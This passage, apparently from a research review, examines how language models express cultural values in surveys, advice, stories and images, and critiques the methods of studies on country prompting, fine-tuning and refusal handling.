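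Even stable answers may not measure culture. Psychologists distinguish reliability, which means getting the same result each time, from validity, which means measuring the intended thing. A bathroom scale that always adds five kilograms is reliable but not valid. Qwen2.5-3B was one of the most reliable models in the study and never changed its answer on seven of the ten questions, yet its position was so secular that it didn't fit on the chart. Its consistency may only mean that a small model defaults to a particular number for each question.

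All the questions were in English, even for models built mainly for Chinese or Arabic speakers. The study therefore can't show how those models would answer the people they were built for.

### Why refusals need separate treatment

Llama3.1-8B refused to answer the questions about homosexuality and abortion in all 30 prompt versions. AceGPT-7B, a model adapted for Arabic, refused the question about national pride in all 30. Neither model has a position on the map because a position requires answers to all ten questions. Some of these refusals were partly due to chance. In the ten repeated runs, which allowed more randomness, AceGPT-7B answered the national pride question five times and Llama3.1-8B answered the homosexuality question three times.

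If a model refused a question thirty times and a program recorded each refusal as the same value, the calculated noise would be zero, and the question would appear to have the model's most reliable answer. Nguyen and Ahmad avoid this by leaving the ratio undefined in such cases.

Recording a refusal as the middle of the scale is also misleading. *EvalMORAAL* (2025), a test of models' moral judgements, coded missing answers as neutral, and acknowledges that this pulls scores towards the midpoint and confuses not answering with being neutral. Nguyen and Ahmad did the same with AceGPT-7B as an illustration. This placed the model at about (0.5, 1.5), nearest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, but that position depends on an answer the model never gave.

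Dropping the refused questions also has a drawback, because models tend to refuse the divisive questions that best distinguish countries. In Wightman and colleagues' study, refusal rates ranged from 0.8 percent for Mistral Large to 20.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. To compare all ten models on the same questions, the researchers had to drop eight questions, mostly about controversial topics or particular institutions.

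Refusals can affect which models researchers study. Qi, Papyshev and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values Prevail?*, chose GPT-3.5 partly because newer models refused more often. Researchers may therefore have the least evidence about the values expressed in surveys by the models with the most safety training.

### Do models match any human group?

Khan and colleagues tested whether changes in question format shift a model's answers as much as answers differ between countries. They gave five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the answer scale, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. The standard deviation between countries was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the format changes often moved a model's answers by more than that.

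A practical task gave similar results. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters to express opposing values, such as individualism and collectivism, and asked the models which letters they preferred. When the models had to give an explanation before their rating, several preferences changed, most of all the one between a long-term and a short-term outlook.

Khan and colleagues also found that a match on a few topics poorly predicts a match on the rest. When they grouped countries by only one or two of six cultural dimensions, the groups resembled those based on all six only slightly more than expected by chance. This happened with both the human data and the models' answers, so it is a weakness of short questionnaires in general. The researchers say their results don't make survey tests of models fundamentally invalid.

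According to Qi and colleagues, Boelaert and colleagues argued in 2024 that models may have response patterns of their own that match no human group.

Libovický's study gives this claim some support. People's opinions on different questions tend to go together. For example, someone who wants religion to play a larger role in society is also more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický measured how strongly the answers to each pair of questions were related, treating each run of a model as one respondent. The patterns for human populations were 0.64 to 0.95 apart, while the models' patterns were roughly 1.1 to 2.1 from the human ones. The Mistral setup that best matched average American answers was still 1.62 from the American pattern. However, repeated runs of one model are not a population, so it isn't clear how closely the patterns should match.

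A model's answers can differ from those of every population and still be closer to some than to others. Qi and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's answers to 47 questions with those of people in 64 countries and territories. The match was better for Western countries and for richer ones, and income was the stronger predictor. If the model's answers were idiosyncratic, the match probably would not improve so regularly with national income.

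### The direction of the bias

All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place, including four from Chinese developers, fell in the self-expression half of the map. The friendly and combative tones moved the models further in that direction on average. Wightman and colleagues used a different survey and newer models, and found that the models' answers were closest to those of richer and more educated Europeans and people in the more Western countries. The Economist tested 25 frontier models and also found a lean towards self-expression.

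The vertical axis is less consistent. In Nguyen and Ahmad's study, six models were on the secular side and four on the traditional side. A model in the self-expression half isn't necessarily Western, since much of Latin America is there too.

Noise could produce part of the models' lean toward trust and tolerance, because a model that answered at random would seem more trusting and more tolerant than the average country. In most surveyed countries, a majority think you need to be very careful with other people, and the average rating for homosexuality is below the middle of the scale. But randomness can't explain the clearest cases, in which GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B rated homosexuality 10 out of 10 every time they answered.

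The evidence therefore supports the claim that models lean towards self-expression when they answer survey questions in English. It doesn't support ranking models by small differences in their coordinates or naming the one country a model most resembles.

### A protocol for survey tests

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by following a few steps:

1. **Fix the method in advance.** Choose the prompts, the tone and the treatment of refusals before collecting any answers. Khan and colleagues recommend registering the plan publicly, as many social scientists do, so that nobody can pick the most striking result afterwards.
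2. **Keep the survey's wording.** Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God", because AceGPT-7B had refused the original question about how important God is. The median ratio for that question was 1.45, and it fell to 0.95 when they restored the original wording.
3. **Balance the order of the options.** The researchers behind *Beyond Marginal Distributions* reversed the options in half of their samples, then converted the answers back to the original scale. *QSTN* (2025) describes a software tool that can reverse or shuffle options automatically.
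4. **Repeat each question.** About 100 samples with normal randomness are enough for a stable average, by Libovický's estimate, but the full distribution of answers can take several hundred. Report the number of refusals for every question.
5. **Show the uncertainty.** Recalculate the model's position many times from random selections of its answers, and draw the area that contains 95 percent of the results. Plot at least one other tone separately, since an average over tones would hide the difference.
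6. **Drop unreliable questions by a fixed rule.** Nguyen and Ahmad suggest excluding any question with a ratio above 1, which would remove a median of four of the ten questions per model. The map needs all ten, so researchers should compare the remaining answers with each country's directly. If the study is about countries, the rule should use the spread between countries instead of the spread between models.

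## Testing whether prompts and fine-tuning widen the range of answers

A model may be able to give answers typical of other populations, even if its default answers don't reflect them. If so, a user in Ghana who gets Finnish-sounding answers by default could get more Ghanaian ones by changing the prompt. Researchers mainly test this by asking the same question in another language, or by country prompting, which means telling the model to answer as a person from a named country. Developers can also try to change the model itself through fine-tuning, a further round of training on a small set of examples.

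Early results for country prompting were encouraging but uneven. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Tao and colleagues found that it improved the match between later GPT versions and 71 to 81 percent of countries, but had no effect or made the match worse for the rest.

### Asking in another language or naming a country

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, compared the two methods directly. They asked ten models 63 questions, 39 from the World Values Survey and 24 from psychologist Geert Hofstede's questionnaire on workplace and personal values. They paired each of 11 countries with its main language, such as Brazil with Portuguese and India with Hindi. The models answered as "a human" in the local language, and as a person from the country in both the local language and English.

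The researchers also tried prompts that gave no perspective, but discarded most of those results because the models switched between answering as people and as machines. GPT-4 sometimes rated leisure time as very important and sometimes as not important at all, saying that an AI doesn't need any.

Naming the country in the prompt and changing the prompt's language both changed the answers. Naming the country helped more, and doing both worked no better than naming the country in English. On average, the answers varied between countries about as much as people's did, but often in the wrong places. Whatever the prompt, the models stayed biased towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. These are the four richest of the 11 countries, which fits the earlier evidence that income predicts a match at least as well as being Western does. Models from American, French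 and Chinese companies all gave similar answers, fairly neutral on most topics and progressive on social tolerance.

Translation complicates any test of how prompt language affects a model's answers. *LLMs and Cultural Values* points out that the survey's official German version translates "having casual sex" as having sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships. The Arabic version asks about sex outside marriage. A model may therefore answer differently in the two languages because the questions differ.

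Country prompts also produced caricatures. Gemini, answering as a Dutch person, described an ideal job leading bicycle tours past windmills and tulip fields. Llama, answering as a Russian, began several answers with "Comrade".

In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) tested the effect of language alone across many more countries. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, how justifiable acts such as tax cheating, divorce and suicide are, using the languages of each country's survey interviews. The answers varied by language, but the gap between Western countries and the rest of the world was smaller than in the surveys. Differences within the West and within the rest of the world were about the same as in the surveys or slightly larger. The model condemned tax cheating and bribery almost equally for every country, while its answers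 on political violence differed more between countries than people's did.

### Language skill without cultural alignment

In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested whether a model reflects a language's speakers better as it becomes more fluent in that language. They used Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. Without naming a country, they prompted each model to imagine surveying ten random people about a topic, then compared the share of imagined answers in favour with the share in real surveys.

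Among three sizes of Google's Gemma, the models with better language skills also had a closer cultural match in all four languages. Among three OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, this clearly held only in English, and in Dutch the match got worse as the models improved. Five of the six models were closer to American than to Dutch values when they answered in Dutch. Three leaned towards American values in Danish, and none did in Portuguese.

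The consistency of a model's answers predicted its cultural match better than its language skills did. This is partly a statistical effect, because random variation weakens any correlation. A model can therefore score higher when its answers become more consistent, even if the values they express don't change.

### Four ways to mention a country

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) found in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* that how a prompt indicates a country matters a great deal. They gave four models 101 World Values Survey questions under 13 country conditions, in seven languages. Some prompts indicated the country only by using the local language. Others added a statement such as "I am from Kenya", told the model to answer as if it were from Kenya, or asked how someone from Kenya would answer.

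The researchers first measured the distance between the model's plain English answer and the country's survey answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then measured how much closer each prompt brought the model:

| Model | Local language only | "I am from…" | Answer as if from… | Predict someone from… |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
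| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing only the language slightly increased the distance for three of the four models. Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which all three ways of naming the country worked about equally well. The prediction prompt reduced GPT-5.4's distance from 0.343 to 0.270, about a fifth, and Claude's by 6 percent. Gemini's result covers fewer questions because it gave no usable answer to 21 percent of the prediction prompts. A real user is most likely to write "I am from Kenya," which helped less than asking for a prediction in three of the four models.

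The prediction prompt also changed GPT-5.4's answers much more than it improved them, moving them by 0.261 on average but bringing them only 0.073 closer to the survey results.

The gains were largest for countries with values far from the models' defaults, such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China. They were small for Britain, the United States and French-speaking Canada, and Qwen's answers moved further from all three. By topic, the models did best on religion and worst on trust in institutions and on democracy. GPT-5.4 missed China's unusually high trust in institutions and overestimated how optimistic Argentines and Colombians are about science. The models seem to reproduce the broad, well-publicised contrasts between countries better than the details.

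The researchers compared one answer per question with a whole population's answers, so some of the remaining distance reflects the lack of variety in a single answer rather than gaps in the model's knowledge. Small differences between prompts could also be noise.

### Do models encode differences that their answers hide?

A wrong answer can mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that it has the knowledge and doesn't use it. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, tried to tell these apart by looking inside three open models, whose internal workings anyone can examine. They built 9,261 everyday scenarios from the Cultural Atlas, an online guide to national customs, covering 75 countries. In one scenario, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the documented custom is to open it later. The models either chose between two options or wrote advice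 in their own words. The table shows how often they followed the local custom:

| Model | Chose it, no country named | Chose it, country named | Wrote it, no country named | Wrote it, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.9 percent | 75.6 percent | 43.7 percent | 58.2 percent |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8 percent | 83.7 percent | 40.4 percent | 63.2 percent |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 75.9 percent | 87.3 percent | 51.9 percent | 74.5 percent |

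Even with the country named, the models recognised the custom in a two-option multiple-choice question 13 to 21 percentage points more often than they wrote it into their advice. Guessing explains some of this gap, but multiple-choice tests still make models look more adaptable than they are in conversation. With no country named, the written advice matched the customs of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 points more often than those of other countries. Naming the country cut that difference to between 7 and 9 points.

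The researchers compared each model's internal state, the long list of numbers it has computed by the time it starts to answer, with and without the country's name. Naming the United States changed the state least in all three models, which suggests that they default to an American setting. The more a country's name changed the state, the more it improved the advice, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.65. Countries with similar World Values Survey answers also tended to have similar internal states, but the correlations were only 0.28 to 0.52, so the models encode cultural differences only roughly.

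A further experiment gave the models a false statement about a custom, such as that Indonesians open presents immediately. In the scenarios that Llama had answered correctly from the country's name alone, it still gave the right advice only 25.5 percent of the time after reading the false statement. When the researchers blocked the model from using that statement while it wrote, the figure rose to 88.9 percent. Gemma's rose from 17.6 to 85.7 percent. This shows that the models still had the knowledge but the prompt had overridden it. Blocking the statement helped much less in scenarios that the models had got wrong from the start, so some knowledge was missing.

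This shows that a false claim can suppress correct answers a model can otherwise give, but it doesn't prove that a default does the same. The scenarios are all in English and treat one documented custom as correct for a whole country.

### Measuring alignment and diversity together

If models already encode some of the differences, training might bring them out. Studies of cultural fine-tuning usually report that cultural alignment rises, meaning the model's answers get closer to those of the people it imitates. *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) checked whether the answers also stay different from one another.

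They gave models personas, short descriptions of a person's country, region, sex, age, class, education and marital status, and had them answer survey questions in character. Both of their scores use the same measure of similarity between two answers:

similarity = 1 − (steps between the answers ÷ (number of options − 1))

This applies to ordered options. For unordered ones, similarity is 1 if the answers are the same and 0 otherwise. Alignment is the average similarity between the model's answers and those of the matching people. Diversity is the average dissimilarity (1 minus similarity) between the model's answers for personas from different countries.

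Suppose a question about trusting foreigners has four options, from 1 (completely) to 4 (not at all). A Moroccan respondent answered 3 and a New Zealander answered 2. The model answers 4 as the Moroccan and 2 as the New Zealander:

- **Alignment:** the similarities to the real people are 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 and 1, an average of 0.83.
- **Diversity:** the model's two answers are two steps apart, so their similarity is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33 and their diversity is 0.67.

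If the model had answered 3 for both, its average alignment would still be 0.83, but its diversity would be 0, so an alignment score alone can't distinguish the two cases. More diversity isn't always better, since the two real people differed by only 0.33.

The researchers fine-tuned six small open models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. A second version left out the United States and Australia. They then tested the models on other respondents from all 14 countries. Alignment rose in every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100, while diversity collapsed:

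| Model | Diversity before fine-tuning | After training on 14 countries | After training without the US and Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 17.5 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3 | 21.6 | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| Llama-3.1 | 24.5 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 31.2 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Qwen-3 | 21.3 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Mistral | 26.9 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Human respondents | 37.9 | – | – |

The human figure reflects individual differences as well as cultural ones, because it compares people from different countries, many of whom would disagree even if they came from the same one. The study gives no figure for people from the same country, so readers can't tell how much of the 37.9 is due to nationality. The models always gave their most probable answer, which hides any variety that repeated sampling would reveal. But the researchers tested the unmodified models in the same way, so the drop after fine-tuning is real.

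### Why fine-tuning flattens the answers

Zhang, Xu and Zhang attribute the collapse to majority anchoring, in which a model learns to give the most common answer whoever it is imitating. People gave the most common answer 50 percent of the time, compared with 39 to 42 percent for the unmodified models. Nine of the 12 fine-tuned versions gave it more often than people did. The fine-tuned versions averaged 1.1 to 1.7 different options per question, compared with 3.6 for people.

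Training that rewards close guesses would be expected to narrow the range of answers, because the popular answer is the safest guess for everyone when a model can't predict who will dissent. A persona's details are weak predictors of any one person's opinions. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Hu and Collier found that such details explain less than 10 percent of the variation in people's answers on most subjective tasks.

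Majority anchoring doesn't explain every case. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8 percent of respondents chose "trust somewhat", while nearly all the fine-tuned models chose "do not trust very much" every time. The researchers describe this as a retreat to a cautious middle option, but "trust somewhat" would have scored higher on their formula.

They also propose a deeper cause. Neural networks tend to learn low-rank solutions, which use only a few independent directions of variation, so fine-tuning may represent many cultures with too few directions. As evidence, they compared the neurons that responded most strongly before and after fine-tuning. In most cases, the fine-tuned model reused less than 10 percent of the original set and added fewer than half as many new neurons as that set contained. The researchers acknowledge that this is consistent with their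 hypothesis but doesn't test it. Counting neurons is also a crude way to estimate rank, because a hundred neurons that always rise and fall together represent only one direction.

Leaving Western answers out of the training data didn't protect other groups. For the Nigerian group that the models matched worst, training on all 14 countries improved the match for three models and worsened it for three. Training without the United States and Australia worsened it for all six.

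The study covers only small models and one training method, in which the model copies example answers. Larger models, or training based on people's preferences, might give different results.

### Moving the error to another group

Fine-tuning can also make a model match one population better and another worse. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* tested this on one question, how important God is in the respondent's life, using 63 personas from the United States, China and Slovakia. For each model, the researchers picked the five personas it matched worst and trained the model on those groups' most common answers to non-religious questions.

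Before training, the five worst personas for Bielik, a Polish model, were all American. Training reduced their distance from the survey by an average of 16.8 percent, and Slovak personas also improved. But the distance for Chinese personas grew by an average of 50.2 percent, and after training, the five worst personas were all older Chinese people.

The average rating of God's importance is 6.7 in the United States, 6.4 in Slovakia and 2.8 in China. Training raised Bielik's answers for everyone, which improved the match for the United States and Slovakia but worsened it for China. Across the 58 personas that the researchers hadn't targeted, gains and losses largely cancelled out, and a standard test showed no significant change. The worse results for China were visible only in the breakdown by country.

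The same method failed on Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model. Its five worst personas were Chinese, and four of them got worse. The test covered only one question and three countries, so it can't show how often this happens, but it does show that an average can hide such declines.

### Sameness across models

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, to see whether different models write alike. Each model repeated itself, and different models often gave very similar replies, sometimes with long identical passages.

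*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined three of the main results of the original hivemind study. The original study reported that metaphors about time fell into two clusters, but several independent checks contradicted this. It also compared replies to the same request with replies to unrelated requests. This comparison makes almost any set of writers look uniform, because any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe. Some similarity remained under a stricter comparison. The re-examination also found that changing the prompt reliably made replies more varied, whereas the original study had concluded that only changes to training would work. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real.

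The most useful baseline is how much people's replies to the same request vary, and the models' replies in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* varied less than that.

### What a fix has to show

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* evaluated a possible fix on both accuracy and variety. It tested recent models, including GPT-5.4 and versions of Gemini 3, on ten countries. With country prompting, the models' answers still fell short of the target country's position on the cultural map and varied much less than people's answers.

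The researchers then turned real respondents' answers to the map's questions into short descriptions of each person's values, and had the models answer other questions as those people. This reduced the error in most cases, especially for countries such as Ghana. The answers were still too uniform, so the researchers spread out the model's probabilities and then tilted them to restore the original average. This brought the variety much closer to the human level, even on questions they hadn't used to set the adjustment. The method improves simulated surveys but not the advice users receive, and it needs survey answers from the population in question.

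Developers who claim to have widened a model's range of answers should report results for each population, including the ones they didn't target and the one the model now matches worst. They should compare how much the model's answers vary with how much real people's answers vary, both between countries and within them. They should also test the model on questions and countries that were absent from training, and assess advice it gives in its own words as well as its multiple-choice answers.

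They should also check that the model hasn't become easier to mislead. After Arif and colleagues fine-tuned their three models on local customs, the models followed those customs in their advice 5 to 12 percentage points more often for the countries used in training. But they also became more likely to accept false claims about a country. When given a false claim, Llama kept to the real custom 6 percent of the time, down from 17 percent before fine-tuning. Adding training examples that corrected false claims raised this to 85 percent and preserved most of the improvement in advice, but also made the model somewhat less likely to accept true statements about a custom.

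Finally, the tests should include prompts that name no country, since most people don't state their nationality when they ask for advice.

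## Testing advice, stories and images

A survey test limits a model to a list of answers. In ordinary use, its responses also involve choices about what to mention, whose interests to weigh and what to recommend, and its survey answers may predict those choices poorly. For example, the models Arif and colleagues tested chose a local custom when given two options more often than they included it in their advice.

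Researchers test open-ended output with matched prompts, which are identical except for the country or language. Judges, who may be people or other AI models, score the output using a coding scheme, a set of rules for turning text or pictures into numbers, such as ratings on a scale from collectivist to individualist. The results are hard to interpret without a human baseline, which few studies have. A baseline requires people from each country to do the same task and judges to score their work by the same rules.

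### An audit of personal advice

The advice study by Jeripity Venkata tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Besides the arranged marriage, its ten dilemmas included a wife whose husband wants her to give up her career, an eldest child with a job offer abroad, and an employee who thinks a manager is wrong. For each of nine countries, the models received every dilemma in the local language, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. The American version was in English and named no country. This made 28 versions of each dilemma and 840 responses across the three models. The summary mentions seven languages, but the appendix lists nine, including English.

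The AI judges, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, used the scale described earlier, on which 5 is the most individualist. The study then subtracted an "anchor", a national average from the World Values Survey converted to the same scale. The average gap was 0.76 towards individualism. The table recalculates each country's gap from the published scores, so some figures differ from the study's own by up to 0.02:

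| Country | Average advice score | Average survey anchor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.86 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 2.76 | +1.19 |
| China | 3.65 | 2.50 | +1.15 |
| Brazil | 4.13 | 3.24 | +0.89 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
| Germany | 4.22 | 3.51 | +0.70 |
| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.65 |
| South Korea | 3.87 | 3.34 | +0.54 |
| Mexico | 3.69 | 3.52 | +0.17 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |

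The study describes the gap as largest for Nigeria and India, but its scores show larger gaps for Russia, China and Brazil than for India. Also, a third of the Nigerian responses came from English prompts that gave no sign the user was Nigerian.

The anchors have a more serious problem. The mistake over the marriage question is one of four, as a comparison with the World Values Survey questionnaire shows:

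| Dilemmas | Item and its topic according to the study | What the item asks about |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of degree, manager, doctor | Q71, authority | Confidence in the government |
| Wife's career | Q75, gender roles | Confidence in universities |
| Arranged marriage, unhappy marriage | Q45, divorce | Greater respect for authority |
| Eldest child abroad, reporting a relative | Q31, obedience | Whether men make better business executives |
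| Therapy, religious event | Q6, religion | Importance of religion |

The anchor values suggest that the study used answers to the wrong questions, and didn't just mislabel the right ones. On Q71, China has the most collectivist score possible and Mexico the most individualist, which makes sense if the question is about trust in government. On Q75, Germany looks less supportive of women's careers than Nigeria. In the World Values Survey's German data, 76 percent of respondents had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in universities, and the study treats this as a traditional view of women.

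Eight of the ten dilemmas therefore have an irrelevant benchmark, so the gaps (0.76 overall, 1.85 for Nigeria and 0.82 for India) don't measure distance from local opinion. The study's finding that models are individualist about family life but deferential at work has the same problem.

The study's conclusion that models hold an outdated picture of Japan as group-oriented has a further flaw. Japan's anchor is 5.00 for four of the dilemmas, and no advice can score above 5, so the models' advice on those four can only match the anchor or fall below it. An average of exactly 5.00 would also require every Japanese respondent to have given the same extreme answer. The researchers probably rescaled each item using the lowest and highest national averages, instead of the ends of the answer scale as the paper describes.

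The advice scores avoid these problems, but they depend on the judges. The two judges' scores correlated at only 0.575, so each set accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. No people checked the scores. The judges also knew the user's country, which could have influenced their scores. The effect may have been small, because the Nigerian prompts that named no country had the same text as the American ones and scored almost the same (4.17 and 4.23).

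Naming a country in an English prompt lowered the average score from 4.23 to 3.71, which is still on the individualist side. It is unclear whether that is too individualist, because several letter writers strongly signal what they want ("I hate it deeply", "I genuinely need help"), and a sympathetic aunt in Lagos might also take their side. To find out, researchers could ask people in each country to answer the same letters and have local raters score both sets of replies without knowing which came from a model.

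### Judgements about places

Models' comparisons of places also reflect values. For *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini 20.3 million questions between March and May 2025. They used 311 comparisons, such as where people are smarter or where the bread is better, across 197 countries and smaller areas in Brazil, the United Kingdom and the United States. A typical question was "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?", and they instructed the model to pick one.

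In early tests, the model answered some questions by always choosing the first country. The researchers therefore asked about every pair in both orders, which took 197 × 196 = 38,612 questions per comparison. A country gained a point if the model chose it both times and lost a point if the model chose the other country both times. Otherwise its score stayed the same. A country that won 80 pairings, lost 100 and tied 16 would score −20, on a scale from −196 to 196.

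When asked where people are smarter, the model ranked every high-income country near the top, along with China and India. It placed most African countries in the lowest group, with Chad last. France ranked first for both bread and artistic people. Wealth doesn't explain every ranking, because Iran came first for poetry, and Brazil and Nigeria ranked high for music. Within New York, London and Rio de Janeiro, the model tended to rate people in whiter or richer neighbourhoods as more beautiful.

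The University of Oxford's *New study finds ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026) attributes the rankings partly to five types of bias. One is availability bias, where a model favours places with plenty of accessible text. Another is proxy bias, where it substitutes something countable for something vague, such as venture capital for entrepreneurial spirit. These explanations are plausible, but Kerche and colleagues inferred them from the maps and did not test the rankings statistically against income or the amount of text about each place.

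The forced choice also makes the model look more opinionated than it would in conversation. When the researchers asked ChatGPT for the best country, it listed several criteria and a range of countries. Even when ChatGPT was told to choose, about 16 percent of the country comparisons ended in ties or refusals, most often when the trait was insulting, such as stupidity. GPT-4o's apparent preferences between nationalities disappeared when Khan and colleagues offered it a neutral option.

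*Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (2024) describes an older test that allowed free answers. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 for lists of countries to consider, using five requests that most countries could plausibly satisfy. Across 50 replies, the countries the model mentioned had a median infant mortality of 3.15 deaths per 1,000 births, compared with 14 in those it left out. This isn't necessarily bad advice, since many users would prefer a country with good healthcare, but it shows that a preference for richer places can appear without a forced choice.

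*AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026), published by the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, covers models' preferences among countries, people, companies, sports and Pokémon. It reports clear differences in whom models favour and trust, and whose success they favour. These rankings need the same check with a neutral option.

### Comparing descriptions with what people consider important

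MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues used a survey of 5,629 people in 13 countries to compare people's own priorities with what models emphasise when describing a culture. Their analysis covers nine of the countries: Brazil, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Mexico and South Korea. It includes no African country, although the survey covered Nigeria and Cameroon.

Google's Gemini labeled the survey answers using 11 categories, such as cuisine, customs and religious rituals. Cuisine made up 14 percent of the labels in France but 1 percent in India, where religious rituals made up 10 percent. The researchers collected 425 descriptions of each country from each model by using each of 85 request templates five times. Gemini recorded which categories each description mentioned, and the researchers correlated the categories' shares in the descriptions with their shares in the survey.

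For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the match worsened with a country's cultural distance from the United States. GPT-4o had the best match for France, Italy and Mexico, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best match for the other six countries. But Gemini wrote the request templates and labelled every answer, including its own, so its lead needs checking with a different judge.

The researchers found that models covered the categories too evenly, while people had clear priorities. The scoring probably exaggerates this difference, because a passing mention counts as much as a full paragraph, and a model's description can touch on every category while a survey answer may be only a few words long. A model that mentioned all 11 categories in every description would give each a share of 9 percent. In Mexico, 53 percent of the human labels were for architecture and physical spaces, so that model would be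 44 percentage points too low on architecture.

This also weakens the study's finding that different models' errors have a correlation of about 0.97. Each error is the model's share minus the human share, which is the same for all three models. Any models that write long, wide-ranging descriptions will therefore appear to make nearly the same mistakes. The researchers conclude that switching models would barely help, but they would need to compare the descriptions directly to show this.

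The labels assigned to human answers may also misrepresent what people meant. One Indian respondent named the Ram temple in Ayodhya and the birthplace of Krishna in Mathura. The software classified this answer as architecture, although both are major religious sites.

### One plot with local scenery

Researchers can code stories by counting local details or by examining the plot, and the two methods can give opposite results. Rettberg and Wigers used the prompt "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story", changing only the nationality. Word counts differed clearly between countries. For example, "village" was common in many countries' stories but rare in American ones, which more often featured small towns.

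Close reading revealed the shared plot described earlier. Of the 50 Norwegian stories, 20 were titled "The Whispering Pines". In most of them, a young woman meets a forest spirit, learns that her village has lost its balance with nature, and brings the community together. In Norway's best-known folktales, by contrast, the hero Askeladden leaves home, outwits his opponents and wins a princess and half a kingdom. The American stories had no spirits, but they too usually ended with a revived community, and 23 of the 50 had titles beginning with "The Last Train".

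The plot also shaped how the stories handled conflict. Palestinian characters faced soldiers, but typically responded with murals, tree planting or festivals. In the Israeli stories, war mostly stayed in the background and the opponents were vague, such as property developers. Rettberg and Wigers suggest that safety training and filtering of violent text both contributed, though they couldn't test either explanation.

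The study has no matched set of human stories for comparison, and human writers also follow formulas. Rettberg and Wigers cite a *New York Times* analysis of 424 films from Hallmark, an American television company, in which 40 percent of the heroines returned to the small town where they grew up. The prompt may also have encouraged clichés, since "a Norwegian story" can be read as a story about being Norwegian. Asking for a story about a nurse in Bergen would test whether the forest spirits still appear.

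### Images by country

Image tests face a similar problem, because a picture can clearly indicate a country and still be wrong about how people live there. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (Alsudais, 2025) tested OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview on pictures of people from 206 countries cooking, drinking coffee, jogging, playing football and working on a laptop. Each model made one picture for each combination of country and activity, for a total of 2,060 across both models.

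Hand labels showed traditional clothing in 28.4 percent of the pictures overall, but in 70.4 percent of those for the Middle East and North Africa and 65.0 percent of those for South Asia. Some of this may be accurate, since many people in both regions wear traditional clothes every day, and the study had no photographs of real people for comparison. But 15.9 percent of the jogging and football pictures showed clothes unsuitable for the activity, which is harder to justify as accurate. This was more common in pictures from Gemini, the newer model (18.2 percent), than in those from DALL-E 3 (13.6 percent).

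Some of the stereotyping began before DALL-E 3 drew anything, because OpenAI's system first expands a user's request into a longer one. The system added the word "traditional" to 88 percent of the cooking requests but 1 percent of the laptop requests. Overall, the word appeared in the expanded requests for half of the pictures with traditional clothing and a sixth of those without it.

*Exposing Blindspots* (2025) tested what five open image models draw by default. It used prompts on 36 subjects, from houses to weddings, and covered China, India, Kenya, Nigeria, South Korea and the United States. Pictures from prompts that named no country most resembled those for the United States, with a similarity of 0.892. The study included no European or Latin American countries, so it shows only that the default is closer to the United States than to the other five. The score was also barely higher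 than the 0.888 between pictures for China and South Korea, two countries the models often failed to distinguish.

### How a test can reward stereotypes

An automatic scorer may prefer the stereotype. Alsudais had three programs rate how well each picture matched its original prompt. CLIP and ALIGN compare images with text numerically, and GPT-4.1 mini is a general AI model that gave its own rating. All three scored pictures with traditional clothing higher, although no prompt had asked for it:

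| Scorer | Traditional clothing | Other clothing |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 33.51 | 32.83 |
| ALIGN | 26.63 | 24.66 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 79.96 | 74.44 |

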